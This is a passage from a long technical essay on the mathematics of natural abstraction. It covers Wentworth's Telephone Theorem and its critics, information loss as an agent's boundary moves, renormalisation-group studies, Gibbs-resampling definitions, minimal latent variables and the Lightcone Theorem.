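The proof doesn't limit the size of the summary. If the source has a thousand independent yes-or-no features and every layer passes them all on, the conserved summary contains all thousand. Wentworth has nevertheless cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact through a "relatively low-dimensional summary". He also once called the claim about small summaries "basically proven", while noting that he hadn't yet dealt with their dimension.

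Chan and colleagues objected that the dimension was the whole point of the claim. They also thought the notation encouraged the mistake, because fₙ looks like the name of a simple, meaningful quantity such as temperature. Writing P(M₁|Mₙ) instead makes it easier to see that the summary may be an enormous table of probabilities with no obvious meaning.

Wentworth accepted the criticism. He said he had been overexcited, and that physics had led him to think of deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice, which arguably isn't true in general. He had been more careful in the discussion of the original post, where he said he still hoped to find simple, common conditions that would limit the dimension. A reader there pointed out that every pixel a person sees is information from a distance, yet the person's model of the world is far smaller. The argument for small summaries therefore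 rests on examples such as the gas, and on any further evidence from experiments.

Lang made a more basic complaint in a comment headed *Uncharitable Summary*, where he called the mathematics "pretty tautological", although he hadn't found the proof trivial. On his reading, the theorem first says that to predict the source from a layer, it is enough to keep the odds that the layer gives. It then says that those odds eventually stop changing much, because a chain can't go on losing information for ever. The charge is fair for the first part, which is true of any two variables. The second part does rule out odds that keep changing substantially in late layers, but it rules them out for every Markov chain and so can't distinguish a gas from a game of telephone.

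Lang thought Wentworth really wanted to replace the odds with something recognisable, like a pressure or an average, and he had no idea how to find such quantities in general. Wentworth hoped that looking for constraints would make this easier. To check whether a quantity is conserved from one layer to the next, you need to examine only those two layers, which is much less work than calculating odds across a huge causal model. This helps when the constraint is exact, as with energy. It helps less with the strings, where no exact constraint exists and you have to know in advance that the average is worth tracking.

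Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also thought that Wentworth had claimed too much. He liked the research direction but couldn't find the support he expected in the mathematics for Wentworth's statements about abstraction. He added that the theorem has content only for infinite chains and isn't the limit of any sensible result about finite ones. This last criticism seems too harsh on the proof, since the equation for the information lost between two layers holds at any distance. It is fairer to the headline claim about constraints. Wentworth admitted that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be, and Chan and colleagues think that most interesting abstractions belong to that case.

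### Turning the chain round

Lang also noticed that the theorem runs in the opposite direction from Wentworth's account of abstraction. The theorem fixes the thing to be predicted, M₁, and moves the observer away from it, whereas Wentworth fixes a nearby object and asks which of its features matter for predicting things further and further away. The theorem alone doesn't justify discarding any detail of the nearby object, because a detail that is useless for one distant prediction may be needed for another.

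When we slide an agent's boundary, the agent and the target both stay where they are and only the cut between them moves. We can still use much of the proof, because a Markov chain also works backwards. If A → B → C is a Markov chain, then so is C → B → A, even though causes run only one way. Let T be the target and let X and Y be two possible boundaries, with X closer to the target. Then

I(T;X) − I(T;Y) = I(T;X|Y)

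The two boundaries give the same odds for the target exactly when the right-hand side is zero, meaning that X adds no information about the target once Y is known. This holds regardless of the direction of causation. The convergence doesn't carry over in the same way, because there are only finitely many layers between a particular agent and a particular target, so the sequence has no limit.

The theorem applies directly to observations. The target is the source, such as the lorry ahead, and the layers run from the lorry through the air, the windscreen and the eye to the brain. Information about the lorry cannot increase along the way. If fog destroys most of it before it reaches the windscreen, the loss happens outside every boundary we might choose, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. But if the windscreen is dirty, a boundary on its outer face and a boundary at the eye would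 give different odds that the lorry is braking.

Actions run the other way, from the agent to the target, and for them the original and reversed chains apply to different questions. Suppose a driver comes to a fork and is equally likely to choose left or right. The wheel turns as the driver intends, but the road is icy, and one time in ten the car slides into the other branch. Each branch leads to a different street.

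| Layer | Information about the driver's choice (bits) | Information about the street the car reaches (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's decision | 1 | 0.53 |
| Position of the wheel | 1 | 0.53 |
| Path of the car | 0.53 | 1 |
| Street reached | 0.53 | 1 |

The middle column follows the theorem's direction, with the driver's choice as the source. No further information about that choice is lost after the ice, so everyone who learns which way the car went, by whatever means, assigns the same odds to what the driver intended.

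The last column takes the street as the target, which is the relevant choice if an action is the part of the agent's state that affects distant things. Moving the boundary from the decision to the wheel changes nothing, but moving it from the wheel to the tyres adds 0.47 bits, because the skid now counts as part of what the agent did. Choosing a more distant target can't widen the gap I(T;X|Y), but it may not narrow it either. If the driver's logbook records the street accurately, the gap will still be 0.47 bits when the target is the logbook entry a year later. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that boundaries close to an agent will agree about the agent's distant effects. They agree only if nothing that enters between them has a lasting effect on the target.

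We can treat the two flows separately only while they don't affect each other. When the driver brakes, the car behind brakes too, and the driver then sees this in the mirror. A boundary around the driver is therefore a complete cut only if it includes the influences in both directions over the whole period. The proof still works for such cuts, but the summary at each boundary then combines actions with observations.

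The same requirement answers another reader's objection that lost information often comes back. If you mishear a remark, you can ask the speaker about it a week later. The speaker remembered it all along, so the sound that first reached your ears was never a complete cut between the two of you. Similarly, a driver who looks away from the road recovers information about the traffic by looking back, so a cut at the windscreen has to include the light from both looks.

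## How far can the boundary move at a finite distance?

Chan and colleagues raise an objection to basing a theory of abstraction on infinite limits. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise destroys every trace of it before it can reach another galaxy. Distance in time has the same effect, since no gear's speed will make a difference at the heat death of the universe. If we kept only what survives forever, we would have to discard most of the concepts people use.

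The objection leaves the Telephone Theorem intact, but we still need to know how much the high-level description changes when an agent's boundary moves a particular distance, such as from the windscreen to the eye. Chan and colleagues also ask whether abstractions come at clearly separate scales or shade into one another. If we could measure the change from each move, we could start to answer that question.

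### The cost of a move

Take a source M₁ and two layers Mₘ and Mₙ, with Mₙ further out. The equation for neighbouring layers holds just as well for layers that are far apart:

I(M₁;Mₘ) − I(M₁;Mₙ) = I(M₁;Mₘ|Mₙ)

We can call this quantity the penalty for moving the boundary from m to n. For a distant target, we replace M₁ with the target and count layers outward from it.

If a move costs c bits, Pinsker's inequality limits the average difference between the two layers' odds to 0.59√c. So anyone who can tolerate an average difference of δ can safely accept a move that costs up to

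c = 2δ²/ln 2 ≈ 2.9δ²

For a tolerance of 5 percentage points, this allows about 0.007 bits. For a tolerance of 1 point, it allows about 0.0003 bits.

The changes also add up. Moving the boundary from layer 10 to layer 30 changes the summary by exactly as much as moving it from 10 to 20 and then from 20 to 30. A long series of moves can therefore change the summary a great deal, even if each move seems negligible.

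### Two bits that fade at different speeds

Suppose the source consists of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. At each step outwards, noise flips the steady bit with probability 0.001 and the fragile bit with probability 0.2. The steady bit could be the direction a gear is turning, and the fragile bit could be some detail of the thermal motion at its surface.

If p is the chance of a flip at each step, then after k steps a bit is wrong with probability

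(1 − (1 − 2p)ᵏ) / 2

The information that remains is 1 bit minus the entropy of that error.

| Steps from the source | Steady bit (bits of information) | Fragile bit (bits of information) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.92 | almost 0 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.56 | almost 0 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.01 |

Near the source, the total falls quickly with each step because the fragile bit is disappearing. After about five steps, hardly any of it is left, and the total falls much more slowly. Much further out, the steady bit disappears as well.

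The next table shows the effect of four slides. The last column gives the largest difference between the probabilities that the two layers assign to any event at the source, averaged over many runs.

| Slide (steps from the source) | Cost (bits) | Limit on the average difference (percentage points) | Actual average difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.31 | 33 | 30 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.04 | 12 | 5 |
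| 10 to 1,000 | 0.91 | 56 | 48 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

Moving the boundary from 1,000 to 2,000 steps loses little, but only because readers at both layers know almost nothing about the source and so have little to disagree about. A useful summary therefore needs both a small loss and a good deal of remaining information. We can call a stretch of layers that meets both conditions a plateau. In this example, the plateau starts about five steps out and lasts for a few dozen steps, depending on how much loss we can accept.

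Pinsker's limit can be much stricter than necessary. With a tolerance of 5 points, it allows us to move the boundary only from 10 steps to 11, but the average difference doesn't reach 5 points until the boundary is at about 35 steps.

On the other hand, an average can hide rare but serious disagreements. Between 5 and 10 steps, the steady bit flips in about one run in 200. When it does, a reader at one layer is 99% sure the gear is turning clockwise and a reader at the other is 99% sure it is turning anticlockwise. Such a disagreement may not matter to someone who wants a rough description of the gear, but it would matter to someone working with their hands near it.

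### What a plateau needs

The plateau exists because the two bits lose correlation with their original values at very different rates. Each step multiplies this correlation by 1 − 2p, which is 0.998 for the steady bit and 0.6 for the fragile one, so it halves about every 346 steps for the steady bit and every 1.4 steps for the fragile one. The plateau begins after several of the fragile bit's half-lives and ends well before one half-life of the steady bit. If the steady bit flipped a tenth as often, the plateau would be about ten times as long.

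A system need not have a gap like this. Suppose the source has many bits, with half-lives of 1 step, 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on. Every time we double the distance, we lose about one more bit. Moving the boundary by ten steps loses very little information when it is already a thousand steps out, but no particular set of bits stands out as the summary. Since no gap separates the scales here, the answer to Chan and colleagues' question depends on the system.

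Wentworth has an argument for plateaus that needs no chain of layers, and it was unpublished when Chan and colleagues described it in 2023. It starts with a target Y and a large number N of variables that carry information about it. We remove the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. Together the removals can lose at most H(Y), the entropy of Y, so at least one loses at most H(Y)/N. Removing any other variable left at that step would have lost no more. Just before that removal, we could therefore recover almost all the information the variables still carried about Y without any one of them.

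If Y has 1 bit of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, at least one removal loses at most 0.001 bits. The hope is that interesting abstractions occur at these points.

The argument is correct, but the information that remains could be zero. For example, if one variable contains all the information about Y and the others contain none, we remove that variable first, and the plateau that follows contains no information about Y. We also remove variables in order of how much information is lost, which needn't match their order of distance from anything, so an agent's boundary may never pass through this plateau as it moves outwards.

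The same counting gives a similar result for chains. If a source has 2 bits of entropy, at most 200 steps can each lose more than 0.01 bits, however long the chain is. There is no limit on the number of steps that lose less. In the example above, only the first six steps each lose more than 0.01 bits, but the later steps together destroy nearly all of the steady bit.

### Wentworth's simulations

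Whether real systems have plateaus is an empirical question. In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), Wentworth looked for compact summaries in a simulated network of 50,000 variables laid out on a plane, with connections only between neighbouring points. Each variable was a weighted sum of the variables with arrows into it, plus independent Gaussian noise. He suggests picturing a solid object whose parts push and pull on each other while heat shakes them.

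He then picked two neighbourhoods far apart, with 109 and 129 variables, and calculated the covariance between every variable in one and every variable in the other. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits these covariances into components. Each component pairs a weighted combination of variables in one neighbourhood with a weighted combination in the other, and its singular value measures how strongly the two combinations covary. The number of singular values above zero is the number of variables a summary needs.

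The largest four were roughly 599,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001. Wentworth thought values as small as the fourth were probably rounding error, and concluded that summarising one neighbourhood to predict the other needed at most seven variables and probably about three. Other runs usually gave between two and five variables.

He also compared the first neighbourhood with a third one, elsewhere in the network. The singular values differed, but the two most important combinations of variables in the first neighbourhood were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. This comparison changes the target instead of sliding the boundary. It suggests that a summary made for one distant place can sometimes serve for another.

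In the test closest to moving a boundary, Wentworth kept the centre of a neighbourhood fixed and expanded its edge. The number of variables on the edge grew, but the number needed for the summary stayed flat. This rules out one trivial explanation, that the summary simply lists everything on the edge.

A flat count doesn't show that the summary at each size had the same content, though, and singular values of a covariance matrix don't measure information in bits. If we recorded one neighbourhood in millimetres instead of metres, all the singular values would be a thousand times larger, but neither neighbourhood would reveal any more about the other. For Gaussian variables the information is

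−½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²)

where the ρᵢ are the correlations between matched combinations, which don't depend on the units. With these correlations Wentworth could have measured the cost of each expansion directly.

Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides on the same theory, lists the same singular values, so it isn't a second test. It does add the useful qualification that we can *pick* the chunks of a system so that their summaries are small. In the simulation, this meant choosing neighbourhoods that were far apart. The method mostly failed when they were very close together or overlapped.

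Two other choices also helped. The connections were local, as they generally are in physical space. When Wentworth tried a random network in which any two variables are only a few steps apart, the summaries grew to about 10 or 12 variables and matched across targets only some of the time. He had also set the strength of the connections near a transition. If the connections are much weaker, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and if they are much stronger, a single component dominates the whole network. He considered the transition the hardest case, so he expected systems on either side of it to have compact summaries too.

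One reader of *Computing Natural Abstractions* pointed out that control systems such as animals and thermostats often estimate a quantity and then act to hold it steady. This takes many carefully matched connections, which a random network would almost never have. The reader wasn't sure whether such connections would affect the abstractions, but agents have them, which is a reason for caution in applying the result to an agent's boundary.

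Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to more complicated systems by treating small regions of them as approximately linear. The plan failed for chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow until they affect everything. He concluded that nobody can tell from a small region alone which information will be lost in such a system. He later said that he and Jeffery Andrade had tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and that this "basically did not work". He said that a calculation of "local" abstractions in a neural network that generates images went quite well. He hadn't written up either experiment when he mentioned them, so it is hard to give them much weight. In 2023, almost two years after he announced the project, Chan and colleagues complained that it still had no major empirical tests.

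### Blocks, buffers and magnets

Physicists have tested a closely related idea more thoroughly. The renormalisation group is a method for working out a system's large-scale behaviour by repeatedly replacing small blocks of it with fewer variables. The difficulty is deciding which variables to keep. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed keeping the ones that carry the most information about distant parts of the system.

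They divide the system into a block V, a buffer around it and an environment E beyond the buffer. They then use a neural network to search for a small set of variables H, calculated from the block, that maximizes the mutual information I(H;E). The buffer keeps the block's immediate surroundings out of the calculation. Without it, H would pick up short-range correlations, such as those between two adjacent atoms. In their experiments, the block, buffer and environment together were three times as wide as the block.

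Koch-Janusz and Ringel first tried the method on the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. When they allowed one summary variable for a block of four spins, the network gave all four the same weight, so the summary was roughly the direction most of them pointed. Physicists had used the same rule since the 1960s. They then applied the method up to four times in a row to grids of 128 by 128 spins, and located the temperature at which the magnet changes phase to within 1%. They also estimated a quantity that describes how correlations spread near that temperature. Their estimate was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1.

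The other test was harder because the right summary does not resemble the original variables. In the dimer model, short rods cover a grid so that every point touches the end of exactly one rod. A separate mathematical argument shows that the arrangement behaves like an electric field on a large scale. The network found combinations of this field's components without being given the argument.

The researchers also added pairs of spins that were strongly coupled to each other but to nothing else. These pairs made a conspicuous, regular pattern, but the network gave them no weight because they carried no information about the environment. A similar network found quite different combinations because it was trained for a different purpose, to reproduce the probabilities of the data themselves.

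In *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018) studied a row of blocks in which each block interacts only with its neighbours. They proved that if a block's summary keeps everything the block reveals about the environment on both sides, then, once we know this summary, the summaries of distant blocks on the left are independent of those on the right. The summary can therefore act as a cut in the coarse model, much as the whole block does in the detailed one, so we can talk about layers at both levels.

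The proof requires the summary to lose no information, which is usually impossible if we fix its size in advance. For the one-dimensional Ising model, Lenggenhager and colleagues calculated that the unwanted long-range interactions in the coarse model became weaker as the summary kept more information.

### Does the width of the buffer matter?

If the best summary changed every time somebody made the buffer a little wider, we couldn't expect it to be robust to the position of a boundary. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, worked out the answer for a large class of systems with short-range interactions. They used the information bottleneck, a method that chooses the summary H to minimise

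I(V;H) − β I(H;E)

The first term penalises a summary for each bit it keeps about the block, and the second rewards it for each bit about the environment. When β is low, the best summary keeps nothing. As β rises past certain thresholds, the best summary keeps one feature of the block, then another. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) contrasts this with most versions of the renormalisation group, in which physicists must decide in advance how to order the features they might discard.

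Gordon and colleagues placed the block and the environment on a long cylinder, separated by a buffer of length L_B. Each component of the correlation between them shrinks by a constant factor per slice of the buffer, just as each bit did in the two-bit example. If the slowest component has the factor λ₁/λ₀, then for a wide buffer

P(v|e) = P(v) · (1 + ε · r_v · r_e), where ε = (λ₁/λ₀)^L_B

Here r_v is a single number calculated from the edge of the block, and r_e is the matching number for the edge of the environment. Nothing else about the block still matters, so the best summary depends only on r_v, and this remains true as the buffer widens further. For the Ising model, r_v is the magnetisation at the block's edge.

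The amount of information does change. Both numbers have an average of zero and a variance of one, so when ε is small the block has about 0.72ε² bits of information about the environment. The threshold for keeping any of it is 1/β ≈ ε². The information and the threshold both fall exponentially as the buffer grows.

The Ising model at its critical temperature, where the magnet changes phase, gives a numerical example. On a large cylinder, the standard theory gives a factor of about 0.46 for the magnetisation across a buffer as long as the circumference, and about 0.002 for the next component, so the summary has already settled on the magnetisation. But the information has no plateau, since it falls from about 0.03 bits at twice the circumference to 0.001 bits at four times. As the boundary moves outwards, the magnetisation remains the right quantity to track, but it becomes less and less reliable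 as a guide.

In this case, the widest moves preserve which feature is worth reading, but not the odds it gives. The strict definition of the same abstraction requires the same odds, so by that definition the summary changes at every slice. An agent's boundary could behave the same way. A driver in thickening fog should keep watching the brake lights of the lorry ahead, even though they become a less reliable guide to whether it is slowing down.

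Gordon and colleagues checked their formula by solving the bottleneck problem numerically for an Ising cylinder only three sites around. The first threshold appeared where they had predicted, and the summary followed the magnetisation at the edge. Their derivation assumes that one component fades more slowly than all the others. If the two slowest components faded at the same rate, the summary would need at least two numbers instead of one.

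Faster components can still get through a narrow buffer. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) develops a much faster version of the neural network method and describes the size of the buffer as setting the scale of the summary. A narrow buffer keeps the local detail needed to predict what happens a few sites away, while a wide one discards that detail and is suited to predicting the far end of the magnet. Similarly, a summary of the gear should include its speed if it is used to predict what happens in the same room, but can leave it out if it is used to predict what happens in another galaxy.

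## Does the summary depend on which sequence of boundaries is used?

Every result so far has taken the sequence of layers as given. Most systems have many such sequences, and the Telephone Theorem gives a separate limiting summary for each. Two people could therefore start with the same agent, move its boundary outwards through different sequences, and end up with different accounts of what matters about it.

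In 2022 Wentworth proposed two ways to define a summary without mentioning any particular sequence, and in 2023 he proved a theorem that supports a third. All three are meant to give a single summary that contains whatever any of the sequences carries, but none of them makes all the sequences agree.

### Different routes out of the same place

Suppose Maria stands in a row of people that stretches away without end on both sides. She knows who won last night's match and whether the bridge is open. She whispers the result to the person on her left and the news of the bridge to the person on her right, and everybody passes on exactly what they hear. As a graph, the row is

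… — L₂ — L₁ — Maria — R₁ — R₂ — …

Any one person is a cut, because the people on one side can affect those on the other only through that person. We can draw at least three sequences of nested cuts outwards from Maria.

| Cuts | Limiting summary of what Maria knows |
|---|---|
| L₁, L₂, L₃, … | who won the match |
| R₁, R₂, R₃, … | whether the bridge is open |
| L₁ and R₁, L₂ and R₂, L₃ and R₃, … | both |

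The Telephone Theorem holds for all three, yet someone far to the left knows nothing about the bridge.

Two sequences of boundaries with different shapes give the same limiting odds for the state of the source, provided they start from the same source and eventually surround everything. Suppose one sequence consists of round shells of air around a toaster, and the other of cubic shells. We can pick a round shell, a cubic shell big enough to enclose it, a round shell big enough to enclose the cubic one, and so on. These shells form one Markov chain, and the odds for the state of the toaster have a single limit along it. The round and cubic sequences must therefore share that limit.

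This also gives a bound at finite distances. A cube between two round shells holds at most as much information about the toaster as the inner shell, and at least as much as the outer one. If the information in the two shells differs by 0.01 bits, replacing either shell with the cube changes the probabilities by at most 6 percentage points on average.

The summary can depend on the sequence when the boundaries extend in only one direction, as Maria's left and right sequences do. Neither sequence ever encloses the other, so we can't merge them. The layers between an agent and a particular distant target usually extend in one direction too. For example, every cut between a driver and the traffic ahead puts the traffic behind the car on the same side as the driver.

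### What survives resampling

Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) starts from the observation that good summaries tend to be available in many places. For example, anyone can estimate a gear's speed by averaging the motion of the atoms in any small patch of its metal, while the exact motion of a single atom is available only at that atom.

To make this precise, he asks what we could still work out about a system after throwing part of it away. The procedure has four steps:

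1. Start with variables X₁, …, X_N, their joint probability distribution and a value for each.
2. Pick one variable at random, discard its value, and draw a new value from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
3. Repeat this for a long time.
4. See what the final values reveal about the original ones.

For example, we would discard one genome from a large collection of human genomes and draw a replacement. Wherever all the others match, the replacement will match them too. Where 10% of the others carry a mutation, the replacement will carry it about 10% of the time, whether or not the discarded genome had it.

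Statisticians know this procedure as Gibbs sampling, and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want it to lose track of its starting point quickly, whereas Wentworth is interested in what it doesn't lose. If X⁰ is the original state and X^∞ the state after a very long run, the surviving information is

F(X⁰) = P(X^∞|X⁰)

which is the full set of odds for the final state, given the original one. Chan and colleagues measure its amount by I(X⁰;X^∞).

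The simplest case has two variables, a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, we can discard either one and restore it from the other without ever losing the original result. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each restoration has a 10% chance of introducing a mistake. After twenty restorations, less than a thousandth of a bit of information about the original toss is left.

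Information can also survive for a long time without any exact copy. Suppose N people measure a stick, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. In each round, we draw a new length for the stick given all the measurements, and then new measurements given the new length. After T rounds, the length has typically drifted by about

σ√(2T/N)

With an error of 1 mm and 10,000 measurements, the length drifts by 0.1 mm in 50 rounds, 1 mm in 5,000 and 10 mm in 500,000. We lose the length completely if the rounds go on forever with a fixed number of measurements, but we keep it almost exactly if we fix the number of rounds and add more and more measurements.

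The same problem arises in any finite system where every combination of values is possible. No information survives an unlimited run, so F is empty. The information can take an extremely long time to disappear, and that time often grows exponentially with the number of variables. Wentworth therefore considers infinitely large systems, where some information can last forever, but he doesn't settle whether the number of variables or the number of steps should go to infinity first.

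The procedure is a calculation that uses someone's probability distribution, not a physical process, so two people with different distributions may find that different information survives it.

### Does F contain every sequence's summary?

Take any sequence of nested cuts that don't overlap, and let f∞ be its limiting summary. Wentworth's claim implies that

f∞ = g(F(X))

for some function g, which depends on the sequence. In Maria's row, F contains both the match result and the news of the bridge. For the cuts to her left, g picks out the match, and for the cuts to her right it picks out the bridge.

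Suppose we resample one variable by discarding it and drawing a replacement. The cuts don't overlap, so the variable belongs to at most one of them. The other cuts keep their values, and we can still work out f∞ from the distant ones, so f∞ hasn't changed. F contains everything that resampling leaves unchanged, so it must contain f∞.

Chan and colleagues proved the Telephone Theorem formally, but they only sketch this argument. They say they can't be sure it can be turned into a proof, and that the original contains little more detail.

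Part of it is sound, because by Lévy's theorem f∞ depends only on what remains after we discard any finite number of the nearest layers, so no finite number of replacements can change it. But F describes the system after infinitely many replacements, which can reach every layer of an infinite system. As with the stick, the outcome may depend on which limit we take first.

We could avoid this difficulty by defining F as everything that no finite number of replacements can change. The claim would follow immediately, but we would have no procedure for calculating F. Neither definition gives any reason to expect F to be small.

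Wentworth also made a stronger claim, that distant cuts become independent once F is known:

I(M₁;Mₙ|F) → 0 as n grows

In the gear, this would mean that someone who knows the overall rotation learns nothing about the rattling of one patch of metal by studying the rattling of a patch far away. F would then account for every connection between distant parts. To support this, Wentworth relied on the result that variables which directly affect only their neighbours still affect only their neighbours directly after we take F into account. According to Chan and colleagues, he later told them that his proof of that result was incorrect. The claim that F contains every f∞ doesn't depend on that result, but the stronger claim does, at least in the form he gave.

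### A system made of pairs

F may also contain a great deal that no sequence carries. Suppose a system consists of 500 independent coin tosses, each recorded in two variables. If we resample one variable at a time, we can restore it from the other copy, so all 500 bits survive. But no sequence carries them, because each toss is recorded in only two places and has no effect on anything else. For the same reason, Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network gave no weight to the strongly coupled pairs of spins they had added to the dimer model.

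Resampling one variable at a time keeps any information that two variables share. Chan and colleagues point out that we have to resample several variables together to keep only information that is available in many places. If both records of a toss happen to be discarded at once, neither can be restored from the other.

Now suppose we add 1,000 more variables to the system that all record which way a gear is turning. The amount that survives in the long run depends on how many variables we resample together.

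| Variables resampled together | Information that survives (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 501 |
| 2 to 999 | 1 |
| 1,000 or more | 0 |

Here the number of variables we resample together, m, hardly matters, because any m from 2 to 999 picks out the gear. Resampling m variables together keeps only the information we could recover after losing any m of them. The choice would therefore matter more in a system where some facts had two copies, others four, others eight, and so on, because different choices of m would give different summaries. In an infinite system, we can avoid choosing m by requiring information to survive the loss of any finite set of variables. A finite system has no such neutral choice, since resampling all the variables together destroys all the information.

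### The smallest variable that makes the parts independent

Later in 2022, Wentworth proposed a definition that uses a latent variable instead of layers and resampling. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die. Someone who doesn't know the bias can use some rolls to help predict others, but once the bias is known, the rolls are independent.

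A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if it makes all the parts of a system independent in this way:

P(X₁, …, X_N|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) · … · P(X_N|Λ)

This condition is easy to meet, because a complete list of the values of all the parts satisfies it. Wentworth therefore asks for the smallest such variable. As Chan and colleagues formalise it, Λ* is minimal if it satisfies mediation and if, for any other Λ that does so,

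Λ* → Λ → X

is a Markov chain. In other words, everything Λ* reveals about the system is also in Λ. If there are two minimal latent variables, each contains everything the other reveals, so they are the same summary under different labels. This holds without any reference to a sequence of cuts.

To connect this with resampling, let Λ be the list of every part of the system except Xᵢ. Once we know Λ, only Xᵢ is uncertain, so it has nothing left to be correlated with, and Λ satisfies mediation. Because Λ* is minimal, Λ must contain everything Λ* reveals about the system. This is true whichever part we leave out, so we can resample any single part without losing what Λ* reveals. Λ* is therefore a function of F.

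Chan and colleagues also call this argument informal and would like to see it made precise. Wentworth's earlier *A Correspondence Theorem* (2020) has a more complete proof of a closely related result, which applies exactly when a model can make deterministic predictions about how some observable variables are related.

That condition rules out many systems, including the coin toss whose record is wrong one time in ten. Any information Λ* gives would have to be available from the toss alone and from the record alone, and the two would have to give the same odds for Λ* in every combination that can occur. All four combinations can occur, so the odds are always the same, and Λ* gives no information about either variable. Knowing Λ* therefore can't remove the correlation between the toss and the record. So this system has no minimal latent variable, and neither does any other pair of correlated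 variables for which every combination is possible.

The 500 pairs are a problem here too. They have a minimal latent variable, but it lists the results of all 500 tosses, because two records of the same toss are independent only given that toss's result.

Wentworth responded to both problems by weakening mediation for infinite systems. The summary need only make any finite set of parts nearly independent of all but a finite number of other parts. A pair of records then counts as an exception, so the summary can omit the toss. He argued that a minimal variable of this kind exists when each part interacts directly with a limited number of neighbours, but his argument uses the claim about F and distant independence whose proof later failed. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) develops a later theory for finite systems that allows for small errors.

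### Exact independence at a finite distance

The Lightcone Theorem avoids the infinite limits by stopping the resampling after a finite number of steps. It applies to a network in which each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours. We start from a state X⁰ drawn from the system's own distribution. At each step we resample a set of variables, no two of which are neighbours, given the current values of their neighbours. We call the state after T steps X.

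The theorem is that, once X⁰ is known, any sets of variables in X that are at least 2T links apart are independent. With T = 10, for example, sets at least 20 links apart are independent. The independence is exact, but Wentworth writes in *The Lightcone Theorem* that a year earlier he would have expected it to hold only approximately, and only for large T.

The name comes from physics, where nothing can affect a place sooner than light could reach it. In his proof, Wentworth picks a region R and imagines a second version of the process that never replaces the ring of variables exactly T links from R. In this version, X⁰ determines the ring's values at every step, so R is independent of everything beyond the ring given X⁰. The effect of freezing the ring spreads at most one link per step. After T steps, it hasn't yet reached R or the variables at least 2T links from R, so these have the same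 joint distribution given X⁰ in both versions. They are therefore independent given X⁰ in the original process too.

A reader suggested a shorter proof, and Wentworth agreed that it would probably work. The final value of a variable depends on X⁰ and on the random draws made along the way. Effects spread one link per step, so after T steps a draw more than T links away can't have affected the variable. Two regions at least 2T links apart therefore share no random draws, and their final values can be related only through X⁰.

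Another reader objected that the theorem discards only information that could never have mattered. Wentworth replied that the useful loss happens during the resampling, which destroys much of the detail in X⁰ before it can affect X. Such detail could have mattered, but noise nearly always wipes it out. He therefore defines the summary as

Λ = P(X|X⁰)

which keeps only what X⁰ reveals about the final state. Distant regions are still independent once Λ is known.

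This restores a version of the stronger claim from 2022, now for finite systems. It applies to every sequence of cuts at once. If M₁ and Mₙ are cuts at least 2T links apart, then

P(M₁|Mₙ) = Σ P(M₁|Λ) · P(Λ|Mₙ), summed over the possible values of Λ

Someone who reads Mₙ can work out the odds for Λ and use them to predict M₁, and nothing else in Mₙ will help. The same Λ works whether the sequence runs left, runs right or consists of shells. But Λ can't necessarily be read off every cut, and a cut far to Maria's left still gives no information about the bridge.

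The number of steps T sets the scale of the summary, like the width of the buffer between a block of magnet and its environment. With T = 0, nothing has been replaced, so Λ is the whole system. As T grows, Λ contains less information about the system but guarantees independence only at greater distances. If no two variables in a network are more than 100 links apart, the theorem guarantees nothing for T above 50. This is a limit on what the proof guarantees, and actual dependence may fade at much shorter distances. One reader pointed out that disturbances in comparable physical systems usually travel more slowly than the maximum speed, so correlations are almost zero even some way inside the light cone.

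### Which choices remain

Λ also depends on the order in which we replace the variables. Take a row of small magnets, each of which usually points the same way as its neighbours, and let T = 1. If we replace the odd-numbered magnets, their new directions depend only on the even-numbered ones, so Λ is the directions of the even-numbered magnets. If we replace the even-numbered magnets instead, Λ is the directions of the odd-numbered ones. Both versions satisfy the theorem and give the overall direction of a long stretch of the row about equally well. But they give different odds for which way individual magnets point, so they aren't strictly the same abstraction.

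*The Lightcone Theorem* lets us divide the system into distant regions however we like, and one reader similarly suspected that different divisions would lead to different abstractions. The exact Λ doesn't depend on the division, because its definition doesn't involve regions. But it may be an enormous table of odds, and Wentworth's plan for compressing it does use a particular division into large regions. He said he hoped different choices would give approximately the same result, probably when T is large enough. He listed approximation and efficient representation as open problems.

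He also described Λ as all the abstractions at a given scale, not yet sorted into separate ones. For a gearbox, it would contain the speed of every gear, without marking which speed belongs to which gear. Sorting them would require a further argument. All these definitions also take the variables as given, which matters when moving the boundary redefines them.

A list of everything that could matter to an agent at a distance can stay the same whichever way we move the boundary, but information about only part of that list crosses a particular boundary. The driver's list would include the speeds of the lorry ahead and the van behind. A boundary across the road ahead gives a good estimate of the lorry's speed but may give hardly any information about the van's, so a prediction based on that boundary alone still depends on the direction in which we moved it.

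## When must two models of the same system share a summary?

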